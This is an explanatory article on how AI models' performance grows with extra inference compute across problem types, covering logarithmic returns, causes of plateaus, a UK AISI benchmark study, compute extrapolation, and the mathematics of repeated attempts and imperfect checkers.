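# Which kinds of problems reward extra AI thinking time and which plateau

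## Thinking time and how its return is measured

Thinking time is the computation an AI model uses on a single problem after training. Researchers also call it test-time compute or inference compute. A model can use more of it by reasoning for longer before it answers, attempting the same problem many times, or searching ahead through possible solutions. On some problems the results keep improving as this computation grows a hundredfold, while on others they level off early. The difference matters for cost, because somebody pays for thinking time on every use of a model. It also matters for safety, because AI may first move far beyond human oversight in the domains where more thinking keeps helping.

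Until late 2024, most progress in AI came from building larger models and training them with more computation. In *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (Forethought, January 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord wrote that developers had run into difficulties training models much larger than OpenAI's GPT-4 and had begun to use more computation for each answer instead. He compares training to sending an employee through school and university, and thinking time to giving that employee longer to do the job.

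### Tokens and reasoning models

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word. It produces them one at a time, and each new token takes another pass through the model's network, so the number of tokens is a rough measure of the computation used. The measure is rough because a token from a large model takes more computation than a token from a small one. A million tokens fill about 1,500 A4 pages, according to *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, a profile of one current model by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis.

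A conventional language model starts on its answer at once, while a reasoning model first writes out a trace that works through the question step by step. Raschka (2026) defines reasoning models this way in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* and warns against taking the word "reasoning" too literally. *Are More Tokens Rational?* (2026) notes that these models keep their thinking tokens separate from their answer tokens. Users often see only a summary of the thinking, or none of it, but they pay for all of it. Anthropic, for example, bills Claude's thinking tokens as ordinary output, according to its *Steering thinking*.

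OpenAI's o1 made reasoning models popular in 2024. About four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model and explained how it had trained it. The method was reinforcement learning, or training by reward. The model attempts a problem, and a program checks the final answer and gives the model a 1 if it is correct or a 0 if it is not. Training then makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. The program can be a symbolic calculator for mathematics, and a compiler or a set of tests for code. DeepSeek rewarded only the final answer and its format. It also tried rewarding the intermediate reasoning but found that this did not help. According to Raschka, rewarding the outcome was enough for the model to learn to write intermediate explanations, backtrack and correct its own mistakes.

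This training requires problems whose answers a program can check, so models learned to reason at length mainly on mathematics and code. It is unclear how far the skill carries over to tasks such as forecasting an election. Much of what the training did was make long thinking useful at all. In October 2025 Ord estimated how much by comparing Anthropic's first reasoning model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, with the model it was probably built from. On hard competition mathematics problems, the reasoning model scored 6 percentage points higher with the same number of tokens. Letting it use chains of thought up to 30 times as long added another 28 points. On graduate-level science questions, the corresponding gains were 9 and 15 points. The estimate covers only one pair of models, and Ord had to assume which model was the base.

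### Three ways to spend it

The simplest way to add thinking time is serial thinking, a single longer attempt in which later steps build on earlier ones. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes a technique called budget forcing, which controls how long a model named s1-32B thinks. When the model has used up its allowance, the experimenters insert the marker that ends its thinking, so it must answer. To prolong the thinking, they suppress that marker and append the word "Wait" to the model's reasoning, which tends to prompt more exploration. With this technique alone, performance on reasoning-intensive tasks rose as the model thought for longer.

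Parallel thinking uses the computation to make many separate attempts at the same problem, then selects one answer from them. A common method is to take the most frequent answer. Another is to let a checker choose, and how well that works depends on the checker.

A model can also search by evaluating partial solutions, extending the promising ones and dropping the rest. In beam search, for example, the system keeps a fixed number of unfinished solutions, extends each by a step, scores the results and continues with only the best. The score may come from a separate evaluator or from the probability that the model assigns to the text.

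These methods can use the same amount of computation and still take very different amounts of time. In *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) therefore count both total tokens, which measure computation, and sequential tokens, which must be generated one after another and so set the shortest possible wait. A hundred parallel attempts of 10,000 tokens each come to a million total tokens but only 10,000 sequential ones. A single attempt of a million tokens uses the same total but takes a hundred times as long. Commercial products also use parallel work to shorten the wait. Raschka notes that the "Ultra" setting of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 works at about the same level of effort as the setting below it but splits the job among four subagents to finish sooner.

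Agarwal and colleagues compared several strategies for spending thinking time on eight openly available models and four sets of reasoning problems, generating more than thirty billion tokens. The best strategy depended on the model, the difficulty of the problem and the compute budget. Performance that plateaus under one strategy may therefore keep improving under another.

### Effort settings

Most users control how much a model thinks through an effort setting, rather than by choosing among these methods. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on November 9, 2026, has five effort levels: low, medium, high (the default), xhigh and max. At low, it skips thinking on simple tasks, and at max, its thinking has no length limit.

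Anthropic's *Effort*, the documentation of this control, calls effort "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget", and the model still decides how much to think for each request. Anyone who wants to plot performance against thinking time therefore has to count the tokens afterwards. According to Anthropic's advice to customers, the high level already provides most of the gain in capability. Gains above that level are uneven and depend on the task, and the step from xhigh to max often brings only a small one.

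That last step can be expensive. At max, Fable 5.2 took 44 minutes and cost $26.54 per task on average in the set of tests that Artificial Analysis uses to rank models. It wrote 275 million output tokens over the whole set, while the median comparable model wrote 73 million. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives a price of $40 per million output tokens, so the output alone comes to about $11,000.

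### The logarithmic graph

The standard graph of how thinking time affects performance has performance on the vertical axis and thinking time on the horizontal axis. The horizontal axis is nearly always logarithmic, so the step from 1,000 tokens to 10,000 is as wide as the step from 10,000 to 100,000. On such a graph, many results form a roughly straight line that slopes upwards, which means that each equal gain in performance requires multiplying the thinking time by about the same factor, rather than adding the same amount.

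The arithmetic is less comfortable. A straight line on this graph means

score = a + b × log₁₀(thinking time),

where a is the score at one unit of thinking time and b is the return, the number of points gained for each tenfold increase. Suppose that b is 30 and that a model scores 20% with one unit. It reaches 50% with 10 units and 80% with 100. The first 30 points cost 9 additional units and the next 30 cost 90. Each equal gain costs ten times as much as the one before it, for as long as the line stays straight. Smaller steps show the same thing. Going from 20% to 30% takes a little over one additional unit, while going from 70% to 80% takes about 54.

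These numbers are close to real ones. In October 2025 Ord observed that a hundredfold increase in thinking time often raises a benchmark score from about 20% to about 80%. OpenAI's graph introducing o1 showed this rise on the AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students. Claude Sonnet 3.7's score rose in much the same way on another version of the AIME, as did the scores of several OpenAI models on ARC-AGI 1, a set of visual puzzles. Ord reads OpenAI's graphs as showing that the same rise through reinforcement learning would take 10,000 times as much of that training.

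Ord noted exceptions to the rule. Some combinations of model, method and benchmark level off below 80%, and some have a different slope, usually a worse one. The pattern is most common on benchmarks that demand a lot of reasoning. The line also can't stay straight forever, because scores must lie between 0% and 100%, so the straight stretch is presumably the middle of an S-shaped curve. The rule is a year old and describes models that newer ones have long overtaken. It is better treated as a typical slope for reasoning problems of medium difficulty than as a law.

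A more recent curve is much shallower. Artificial Analysis (2026) ran Claude Fable 5.1, the predecessor of Fable 5.2, at all five effort levels on an earlier version of its index. Output rose from 13.1 million tokens at low effort to 143.7 million at max, a factor of 11, and the score rose from 58 to 66. The gain was just under 8 points per tenfold increase in tokens, about a quarter of the slope in Ord's rule. The slope may be lower partly because the index mixes many kinds of task, and partly because a model on its lowest setting already does some thinking on hard problems, so the curve leaves out the gains that take the fewest extra tokens.

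The step from xhigh to max looks like a plateau, but it roughly fits the curve's straight-line trend on a logarithmic cost axis. The score rose by one point, from 65 to 66, while the cost per task rose 38%, from $2.72 to $3.76. At 8 points per tenfold increase in cost, a 38% increase should add about one point. The check is loose because cost stands in for tokens and the scores are whole numbers. Only a gain smaller than the trend predicts would suggest that the curve has begun to flatten.

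To compare two models, testers need a single number from each model's curve. METR (2026), an organisation that tests the abilities of AI models, describes two options. The first is the score at a high level of spending, which depends on where the testers stopped unless the curve had levelled off by then. The second is the least spending needed to reach a chosen score. It suits questions about efficiency but has no finite value for a model that cannot reach that score. Interpreting either number therefore requires some idea of whether and where the curve levels off.

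### Larger tasks and more expensive thinking

The computation that AI models use per task has grown greatly since the first reasoning models. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* (2026) argues that not all of this growth should be read as improving performance through more thinking time. Costs can rise because models take on larger tasks, which would also take a person longer, or because models cost more relative to a person doing the same task.

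Suppose a model does an hour of an engineer's work, worth $100, for $5, and its successor does a ten-hour job, worth $1,000, for $50. The bill is ten times higher, but the model still costs 5% of what the engineer does. Now suppose a model often fails the one-hour task at $5 but usually succeeds at $50 because it thinks longer about the same problem. Its cost has risen from 5% of the engineer's to 50%. Only the second case is one where extra thinking time buys better performance, and this reaches a limit once the model costs more than the engineer.

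Redwood Research expects that, for any given model, the cost of short tasks grows in proportion to their length, as it does for people. It expects returns to level off beyond some length, with more capable models reaching that point on longer tasks. In domains where answers are easy to check, there may be a long stretch in between where returns are poor but still worthwhile. For instance, a task twice as long might take eight times the computation. At that rate, a tenfold increase in spending would let the model handle tasks only 2.2 times as long, whereas a person could handle tasks ten times as long.

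The curves behind this account use openly invented data to illustrate an expectation. The post's view that most of the progress in 2025 did not come from spending more relative to human cost is likewise a suspicion, not a measurement. It mentions a likely exception, the gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which probably owed something to much heavier use of thinking time. Ord is more pessimistic about costs and has argued that they may be growing faster than the length of the tasks. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* replies that the price of reaching any fixed level of capability falls quickly, so a task that is expensive when a model first manages it may not stay expensive.

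A fair test of the return on thinking time keeps the model and the problems fixed and varies only the amount of thinking. Comparing an older model with a new one that uses more tokens to complete longer projects can't isolate that return, because the model, the problems and the amount of thinking all differ.

Fair tests already show that the return on thinking time depends on the kind of problem. The benchmark *GIM* (2026) scores each model separately at each effort level and places all the results on one scale of ability. Moving from low to medium effort helped most on spatial and intuitive tasks, by 0.42 on that scale, and least on constraint-satisfaction tasks, by 0.17. From medium to high, the gain on spatial tasks shrank to between 0.12 and 0.13, while the gain on constraint tasks rose to 0.21. Logical reasoning gained the most from this second step, 0.26. Because the ranking changes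 from one step to the next, a comparison of domains has to cover the full range of effort levels. The domains with enough evidence to attempt this are mathematics, code and cybersecurity, games, forecasting, persuasion and advice, and long-term planning and research.

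## What a plateau can mean

A plateau is a range of thinking time in which additional thinking brings little or no improvement. The cutoff for "little" is a convention. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) sets it at 1 percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens, measured over the last doubling of the budget. The paper compares seven benchmarks under nearly the same rules. Its five authors all work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models.

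A curve may plateau well below the ceiling, which is the best score that any amount of thinking could reach. It may rise again once the testers change the limits, the method or the model, but they can't tell from the plateau alone which of these changes would help.

A plateau can also be an artefact of the graph. Besides the straight-line trend, METR describes another common pattern, the power law, in which each tenfold increase in spending multiplies the score by a fixed factor. With an exponent of 0.3, for example, ten times the spending doubles the score. Only a measure with no upper limit, such as the speed of a program, can keep growing like that. If only the spending axis is logarithmic, a power-law curve starts nearly flat and then bends upwards, so testers who stop early can mistake its beginning for a plateau.

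### Five reasons a curve goes flat

The score may be close to its maximum, which can be below 100% because some questions or graders are faulty. Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions from many academic fields, relies on a language model to compare answers with the official ones. When McFadyen and colleagues checked a sample, their grader had rejected 22 of 184 answers that two stronger models agreed were correct. Nearly all the grader's errors came from 3 of the 20 questions in the sample. Extra thinking can't help on a question where the grader rejects the right answer. The sign of this kind of plateau is a high score, with every strong model failing the same few problems. On harder problems of the same type, scores should rise again with more thinking.

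A plateau can also occur because the test limits the model's tokens, steps or hours, or allows only one answer. The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a company network, would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model completed it on a budget of less than 30 million tokens. Testers who stopped at 10 million would have recorded no completions at any budget they tried. These limits affect long tasks first, because a task needs more tokens the longer it would take a person. Testers can usually spot this cause in the logs, because many of the failed runs end at the limit. They can check by raising the limit or allowing another answer.

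Training can set a limit too. Reinforcement learning for reasoning caps the length of each attempt, and a model may not learn to use anything much longer. *e3* (2025) found that the thinking models of its time gained almost nothing when their allowance rose from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens. *Reasoning Cache* (2026) describes earlier work in which models kept improving beyond the training length, but typically stalled by three or four times that length. The kind of training also matters. In *Think Deep, Think Fast*, general-purpose models failed to match the accuracy of reasoning models even with ten times as much thinking time. If training length causes a plateau, a model should stop improving at about the same number of tokens on quite different problems, and a model trained on longer attempts should keep improving on them past that point.

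A plateau can mean that the model is stuck and keeps returning to the same answer, even with tokens to spare. This is visible in the transcript. Another sign is that several fresh attempts solve problems that a single long attempt didn't, because a fresh attempt doesn't build on the earlier mistake.

The remaining possibility is a real ceiling in the problem, for instance because the information needed to answer it isn't available. The evidence for such a ceiling comes mostly from ruling out other explanations. Testers have to rule out faulty grading and tight limits, and different models, methods and tools all have to stop at about the same score. *The Deterministic Horizon* (Yiu, 2026) describes a plateau that fails this test. The tasks required models to track an exactly determined state through many steps. Without tools, accuracy fell below 50% at a depth between 19 and 31. On one test,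 the twelve models scored 17–42% with written reasoning alone and 76–94% with tools. Further training on reasoning of the ideal length added less than 3 points, which Yiu takes as support for a limit in the models' architecture. Whatever the exact cause, the improvement with tools shows that the limit was in the models' unaided reasoning, not in the problem.

### The seven-benchmark study

McFadyen and colleagues tried to remove as many artificial limits as they could. Their main experiment tested six models: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and OpenAI's GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4. The companies released these models between May 2025 and March 2026 and have since released stronger ones, so the shapes of the curves now matter more than the scores.

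These models attempted tasks from five benchmarks. They attempted 86 tasks from TerminalBench 2.0, which require typing commands into a computer terminal, 100 real software engineering problems from SWE-Bench Pro, and 12 expert-level mathematics problems from FrontierMath. They also attempted 100 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, excluding multiple-choice questions because a persistent model could have guessed the answers. The last 100 tasks came from the hard part of HealthBench, where a model responds to a medical conversation and a grader scores the response using criteria written by physicians.

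The paper also includes comparable results that AISI already had on two cybersecurity benchmarks. Ten models attempted the first, a set of 71 capture-the-flag exercises in which a model exploits a weakness in a small system to obtain hidden text. Five models attempted the second, a 32-step attack called The Last Ones. Both groups included Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

Each run had a budget of 5 million tokens on Humanity's Last Exam, 10 million on TerminalBench, FrontierMath and HealthBench, 30 million on SWE-Bench Pro, 50 million on the capture-the-flag exercises and up to 100 million on The Last Ones. These budgets count both what a model reads and what it writes, so a long run probably uses much of its budget rereading its own history. In the main experiment, each call to the model allowed 16,000 reasoning tokens. Once the running text passed 130,000 tokens, the model replaced the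 earlier part with a summary and continued.

A model could submit up to 999 answers in one run. Each model made five runs at each task without feedback, where the system confirmed only that it had saved each answer, and five with feedback, where the system showed whether each answer was correct or, on HealthBench, how many points it earned. Runs with feedback ended at the first fully correct answer. A separate language model could end any run after three or more consecutive submissions with the same meaning.

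### How the study keeps score

A run earns credit for its best submission, from the moment it first makes that submission, and keeps the credit whatever it submits later. Suppose that run *i* achieves its best score, *s*, after κ tokens. Its curve is then

S(t) = 0 for t < κ, and S(t) = s for t ≥ κ,

and the published curve is the average over all runs. Such a curve can rise or stay level but can't fall, so cases where longer thinking makes answers worse leave no trace in it.

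This rule is lenient when models get no feedback, because a model that replaces a correct answer with a wrong one still counts as successful, even if it couldn't have told which was correct. McFadyen and colleagues also tried counting only the first or only the last submission. Solve rates fell on most benchmarks, and most of all on HealthBench, where models reached a good answer and then moved away from it. They didn't fall on SWE-Bench Pro, because models that found a correct answer kept it. The curves are therefore closer to a measure of whether a model can find a correct answer than of whether a user would receive one.

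### Where the curves flattened

All six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens, as were all ten on the capture-the-flag exercises at 50 million. Models solved about 8% of those exercises only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more, according to AISI, and the latest models kept improving beyond 100 million. On The Last Ones, three of the five models were still improving. The oldest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, plateaued, apparently because it had reached the limit of its ability. The newest, Mythos Preview, also plateaued, probably because it had already completed most of the steps.

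On FrontierMath, Opus 4 and GPT-5 plateaued early, while later models generally kept improving at larger budgets. On Humanity's Last Exam, no model plateaued before 64,000 tokens, the usual budget. Without feedback, five of the six plateaued between 64,000 and 5 million tokens, and only Opus 4.6 was still improving at 5 million. With feedback, Opus 4 was also still improving at that point.

Results on SWE-Bench Pro showed no clear pattern. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 were still above the line both with and without feedback, Opus 4.5 only without it, and Opus 4.6 only with it. On HealthBench, all six models leveled off within 16,000 tokens.

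The models' mixed classifications on SWE-Bench Pro may come from the threshold, which is a gain of 1 point per tenfold increase in budget. A doubling is about 0.3 of a tenfold increase, so a curve counts as "still rising" if it gains at least 0.3 points between half the budget and all of it. Each model made 500 runs per condition on SWE-Bench Pro, and 0.3% of 500 is 1.5 runs, so a curve with one success in the second half of the budget is "flat" and a curve with two is "still rising". On FrontierMath, with 60 runs per condition, one such success is enough to make a curve "still rising". The classification is more reliable where all the models agree, as on TerminalBench, the capture-the-flag exercises and HealthBench.

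### Gains per tenfold increase

The study also reports how much each benchmark score rose between the largest budget that published tests typically use and the study's own larger budget, averaged over the six models and both conditions. Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath gained by far the most, almost 12 points each. TerminalBench gained only 1.3 points, and McFadyen and colleagues conclude that the software engineering benchmarks have "little headroom beyond typical budgets".

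However, the budget for Humanity's Last Exam grew 78-fold, while TerminalBench's grew by only 37%, from the roughly 7.3 million tokens that published tests already allow to 10 million. Comparing the returns requires dividing each gain by the number of tenfold increases in budget, which is the base-10 logarithm of the larger budget over the smaller. For TerminalBench, log₁₀(10 / 7.3) is 0.137, so its gain of 1.26 works out to about 9 per tenfold increase.

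| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Study's budget (tokens) | Gain (points) | Tenfold increases | Gain per tenfold |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 1.00 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 0.14 | 9.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 1.89 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 0.27 | 1.0 |
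| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 2.80 | 0.1 |

TerminalBench moves from a distant third to second, and Humanity's Last Exam drops from first to third. SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench, which were tied at 0.3 points, now differ by a factor of almost nine. The calculation also explains why the study found little headroom on TerminalBench and, a page later, continued growth in all six models. This happened because the return there was still good, but the test added very little extra budget.

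The order of the top three is uncertain. TerminalBench's gain has a reported spread of ±1.0 points, which puts its slope between 2 and 16 points per tenfold increase in budget. Its starting budget is also an estimate, because published tests limit time rather than tokens. FrontierMath's gain has a spread of ±11 points and is based on only 12 problems. For Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points with feedback and 8.3 without, or about 8 and 4 points per tenfold increase.

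These slopes also describe only the largest token budgets on each curve. AISI found that performance on the two software benchmarks rose by about 25% between 1 million and 10 million tokens. SWE-Bench Pro's slope of 1 is therefore a poor guide to how much extra tokens help at smaller budgets.

### Why the runs ended

A model may stop before using its full token budget. Without feedback, every HealthBench run ended because the model was repeating itself, before it had used its 10 million tokens. Repetition also ended 98% of runs on Humanity's Last Exam, 94% on FrontierMath and 92% on SWE-Bench Pro. The exception was TerminalBench, where 34% of runs without feedback and 39% of unsuccessful runs with feedback used up the budget, so the budget was still limiting the models.

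On HealthBench, the models settled on an answer, and the rule against repetition stopped them before they had done 10 million tokens of medical reasoning. The slope of 0.1 therefore doesn't show that this much reasoning achieves nothing.

The same results help test the other explanations. HealthBench scores were far from the maximum, with a median best score of 0.38 out of 1. A general limit on how long these models can usefully work is unlikely, because the same six models kept improving on TerminalBench up to 10 million tokens. A real ceiling is harder to rule out, because newer models did hardly better than older ones, as would happen if there were a ceiling. McFadyen and colleagues suggest three possible explanations, which their data can't separate: the questions may depend on knowledge that the models either have or lack, the grader may not distinguish good answers from better ones,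 or their set-up may not suit the task.

### Retries and fresh attempts

Submitting more than one answer helped on all five main benchmarks. Averaged over both conditions, the gain from the first submission to the best one ranged from 6.4 points on FrontierMath to 17.3 on Humanity's Last Exam. A test that allows only one answer would not have measured these gains.

The paper also compares serial with parallel thinking at the same total budget. It splits each benchmark's full budget among as many as ten separate runs and counts a task as solved if any run solves it. This measures coverage, so someone using the runs would still have to identify the right answer. In both comparisons, a HealthBench answer counts as a success if it scores at least 0.38.

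| Benchmark | Gain from retries, no feedback | Gain from retries, with feedback | One long run | Ten shorter runs | Total tokens at which ten overtake one |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| FrontierMath | 5.3 | 7.5 | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million |
| TerminalBench | 8.4 | 12.4 | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 12.7 | 16.0 | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |
| HealthBench | 12.7 | 15.7 | 50.1% | 78.4% | 23,000 |
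| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.3 | 25.2 | 41.7% | 60.6% | 219,000 |

Feedback made the biggest difference on Humanity's Last Exam, where being told "wrong" leads a model to try something else. Models needed 12 or 13 submissions to reach 90% of the gain on that benchmark, compared with 3 or 4 on FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro. On TerminalBench they needed 5 with feedback and 14 without. Feedback had a statistically significant effect on eventual success only on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro. Few people asking an expert question have an infallible grader, so the 25-point gain matters mainly for work where a checker exists.

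Splitting the budget among separate runs helped most on Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench, the two benchmarks that need no tools and no continuing work in a computer environment. For mathematics and software, ten runs outperformed one only near the full budget, because each run needs a lot of work before it makes progress. Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench questions take less work per attempt, and a new attempt can avoid an answer that a long one keeps repeating.

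Lenient grading doesn't explain the gain on Humanity's Last Exam. The grader wrongly accepted 1 of 2,186 incorrect answers, which could add at most about half a point over ten attempts. On HealthBench, grading errors may account for some of the 28-point gain. The grader scored 17% of the checked answers at least 0.2 too high and 18% at least 0.2 too low. McFadyen and colleagues argue that such errors cancel on average, but they cancel less well when only one of ten attempts has to pass, because the highest of ten noisy scores tends to be too high. The errors cluster on particular tasks, which limits this effect.

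Newer models used long runs better and gained less from splitting the budget into short ones. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short runs than with one long run. The newer models also solved harder tasks and succeeded more consistently. Once they began to solve tasks, their curves rose more steeply on FrontierMath, TerminalBench and the capture-the-flag exercises.

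### Compute extrapolation

A plateau may mean that a model can't benefit from more thinking than it did in training. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, an essay for Forethought, calls the ability to do so compute extrapolation. If training allowed at most 100,000 tokens of reasoning per problem, a model without this ability improves up to that length and then stops improving, while a model that has it may still benefit from a million or even a billion tokens.

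A single enormous training task would distort this definition, because a model learns little from one example. Tillman therefore sets the reference point, N, so that 99% of training computation goes to tasks that each use no more than N. Improvement beyond N counts as extrapolation if it comes from the same method of spending computation.

Tillman proposes two measurements. The "ceiling" is the multiple of N at which improvement stops, so it is an amount of computation and not a best possible score. If performance rises until 20 times N, the extrapolation ceiling is 20. The "slope" compares the gain beyond N with the gain that the earlier trend predicts. If f is the curve fitted to results below N, the slope is the number p for which

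performance at C = f(N) + p × [f(C) − f(N)],

where C is some amount of computation larger than N. Take a model that scores 50% at N and gains 30 points per tenfold increase. The trend predicts 80% at ten times N. If the model actually reaches 65%, p is 0.5. A p of 1 means that passing the training maximum makes no difference to the return, and a p of 0 means a plateau.

Tillman thinks early reasoning models such as o1 and R1 had little or no compute extrapolation, and that developers began to master it only within the past twelve months, perhaps only in some domains. The results in *e3* and *Reasoning Cache* fit the claim about early models. In Tillman's terms, the methods that stalled at three or four times the training length had an extrapolation ceiling of 3 or 4.

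The evidence for the recent change is more ambiguous. Later models kept improving on FrontierMath at budgets where Opus 4 and GPT-5 had plateaued. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* found plateaus among models from every release period, but also found that the largest useful token budget grew over time. Compute extrapolation would produce both findings, but so would a shift by developers to training on longer tasks, which would raise N itself. Developers don't publish N, and Tillman acknowledges that outsiders mostly can't tell the two explanations apart.

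The two sources also disagree about the gain per token. MIRI found no consistent trend, whereas McFadyen and colleagues found steeper curves for newer models on three of six benchmarks. A longer useful range doesn't require a steeper curve, so this disagreement isn't strong evidence for or against Tillman.

It is also hard to say whether long agent runs extrapolate beyond training. A 10-million-token run in AISI's study consists of many calls joined by summaries, each call using at most 16,000 reasoning tokens. The whole run may be far longer than anything in training while each call is a familiar length. Whether the run counts as extrapolation depends on whether training used the same system of summaries. Tillman expects better management of such long contexts, and of many agents working together, to raise both the ceiling and the slope.

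The slope also depends on the curve that testers fit below N. A straight-line fit eventually predicts scores above 100%, and p then falls even if the model uses its extra thinking as well as before. A cleaner test would take a model with a known training length and give it unsolved problems hard enough to leave room for improvement. It would have to cover several domains, because Tillman expects high ceilings mainly where partial progress is easy to recognise, as in mathematics and cybersecurity.

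## Finding an answer and recognising it

Spending extra thinking time on many separate attempts at a problem helps only if at least one attempt is right and something then picks it out. The chance that at least one is right usually keeps growing with the number of attempts, but the chance of recognising it depends on the checker and can level off much sooner.

### Coverage

Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt and the attempts are independent. It fails k times in a row with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one right answer is

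coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If p, the chance that a single attempt is right, is 0.001, a hundred attempts include a right answer 9.5% of the time, a thousand about 63% of the time and ten thousand more than 99.99% of the time. A right answer becomes likely as the number of attempts approaches 1/p, and from there the chance of failure shrinks exponentially. More attempts don't help if p is zero.

Coverage of a whole benchmark grows much more slowly than this. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) ran models that are now old and small up to 10,000 times per problem. Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved 82.9% of 128 problems from MATH, a set of mathematics problems, at least once in 100 attempts and 98.44% in 10,000. A hundred times as many attempts cut the unsolved share by a factor of 11, from 17.1% to about 1.6%. If all the problems had been equally hard, just 100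 more attempts would have cut it from 17.1% to about 3%.

The curves that Brown and colleagues measured roughly follow a power law: each tenfold increase in attempts divides the failures by about the same number. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explained how this can happen when every single problem improves exponentially. The cause is the mixture of difficulties. In the simplest case, p is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the problems, and the average failure rate is

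∫₀¹ (1 − p)^k dp = 1/(k + 1).

In the mixture, nine attempts leave 10% of the problems unsolved, 99 leave 1% and 999 leave 0.1%. On a single problem with p = 0.5, nine attempts all fail only 0.2% of the time. The easy problems in the mixture are solved within a few attempts, so the later attempts go to problems that the model hardly ever solves.

For large k, the average failure rate depends on how many problems have a p close to zero. If their density near zero is proportional to p^(b−1), the average failure rate eventually falls in proportion to k^(−b). The even spread is the case b = 1. With b = 0.3, more problems are nearly impossible, and making ten times as many attempts only halves the failure rate. Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse under mild conditions, so a power law in the failure rate implies a density of this form near zero. They found an exception to the power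 law in data on jailbreaking, where attackers try many prompts to make a model break its rules. One version of Llama 3 was jailbroken on every request within the permitted number of attempts. Because there was no group of nearly impossible requests, the attackers' failure rate fell faster than any power law.

A different mixture of problems produces the straight line on a logarithmic graph that Ord described. If the problems are spread evenly over the logarithm of p, as many have p between 0.001 and 0.01 as between 0.01 and 0.1. Each tenfold increase in attempts then brings roughly the same number of new problems within reach, until even the hardest are within reach.

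Average accuracy is therefore a poor basis for forecasting the results of repeated attempts. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves a MATH problem 27% of the time on average. If all problems were equally hard, it would solve 96% of them at least once in ten attempts. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, used the measured rate for each problem and got 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128. Models also tend to fail on the same problems, which limits the gain from mixing them. Mixing Llama-3-8B-Instruct with Google's Gemma-7B gained 1.6 points, compared with the 5 expected if their failures were independent.

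Extrapolating a coverage curve is risky for a related reason. If a model fails a problem 100 times, its chance of success per attempt, p, may be zero, or it may be 0.001, in which case a few thousand attempts would probably solve the problem. The 100 failures can't show which is true. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) proves more generally that a fixed number of attempts per problem leaves coverage at larger numbers of attempts partly undetermined, however many problems the benchmark contains. Extrapolating with a fitted power law therefore means assuming that the curve keeps the same shape.

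Developers can still use such fits to decide what to train. In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) described the spread of p with Beta distributions, a flexible family of curves, and looked for the model that gives the most coverage for a fixed compute budget. The best choice was a much smaller model trained on far more text than the usual rule recommends, because a small model can make more attempts with the same compute. The fits used models with fewer than a billion parameters and simple tasks. The advice also works only if something can recognise the right attempt.

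### A checker that makes mistakes

Suppose a checker accepts every right answer and also a fraction f of the wrong ones, and the system returns the first answer that the checker accepts. Each attempt is right and accepted with probability p, or wrong and accepted with probability (1 − p)f. Otherwise the system tries again. The first accepted answer is therefore right with probability

p / (p + (1 − p)f).

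The number of attempts doesn't appear in this formula. With p = 0.001, if a checker passes one wrong answer in a hundred, only 9% of the answers it passes are right, because it passes about ten wrong answers for every right one. If it passes one wrong answer in ten thousand, 91% of the answers it passes are right.

Iyengar derives what happens on the way to that limit, for a checker that may also reject right answers. If it accepts a right answer with probability t, then a = tp is the chance that an attempt is both right and accepted, and s = a + (1 − p)f is the chance that the checker accepts it at all. After k attempts,

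success = (a/s) × [1 − (1 − s)^k].

The bracket is the chance that the checker has accepted anything yet, and a/s is the chance that an accepted answer is right. For a problem with p = 0.001 and a checker that never rejects a right answer, the formula gives these success rates:

| Attempts | Perfect checker | Passes 1 wrong answer in 10,000 | Passes 1 wrong answer in 100 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 9.5% | 9.5% | 6.1% |
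| 1,000 | 63.2% | 60.7% | 9.1% |
| 10,000 | >99.9% | 90.9% | 9.1% |

At 100 attempts, the better of the two imperfect checkers is as good as a perfect one. A tester who stopped there would see no sign of the plateau at 91%.

An accepted answer is more likely to be right than wrong only if f, the share of wrong answers the checker accepts, is smaller than about p, the chance that a single attempt is right. Harder problems therefore need stricter checkers. If a model solves a problem once in a million attempts, an accepted answer is right only 1% of the time, even with the checker that passes one wrong answer in ten thousand. Late successes on a benchmark are also less trustworthy than early ones, because the problems that remain after many attempts are those with low p. With f = 0.01, an accepted answer is 99% likely to be right on a problem with p = 0.5 and 9% likely on one with p = 0.001.

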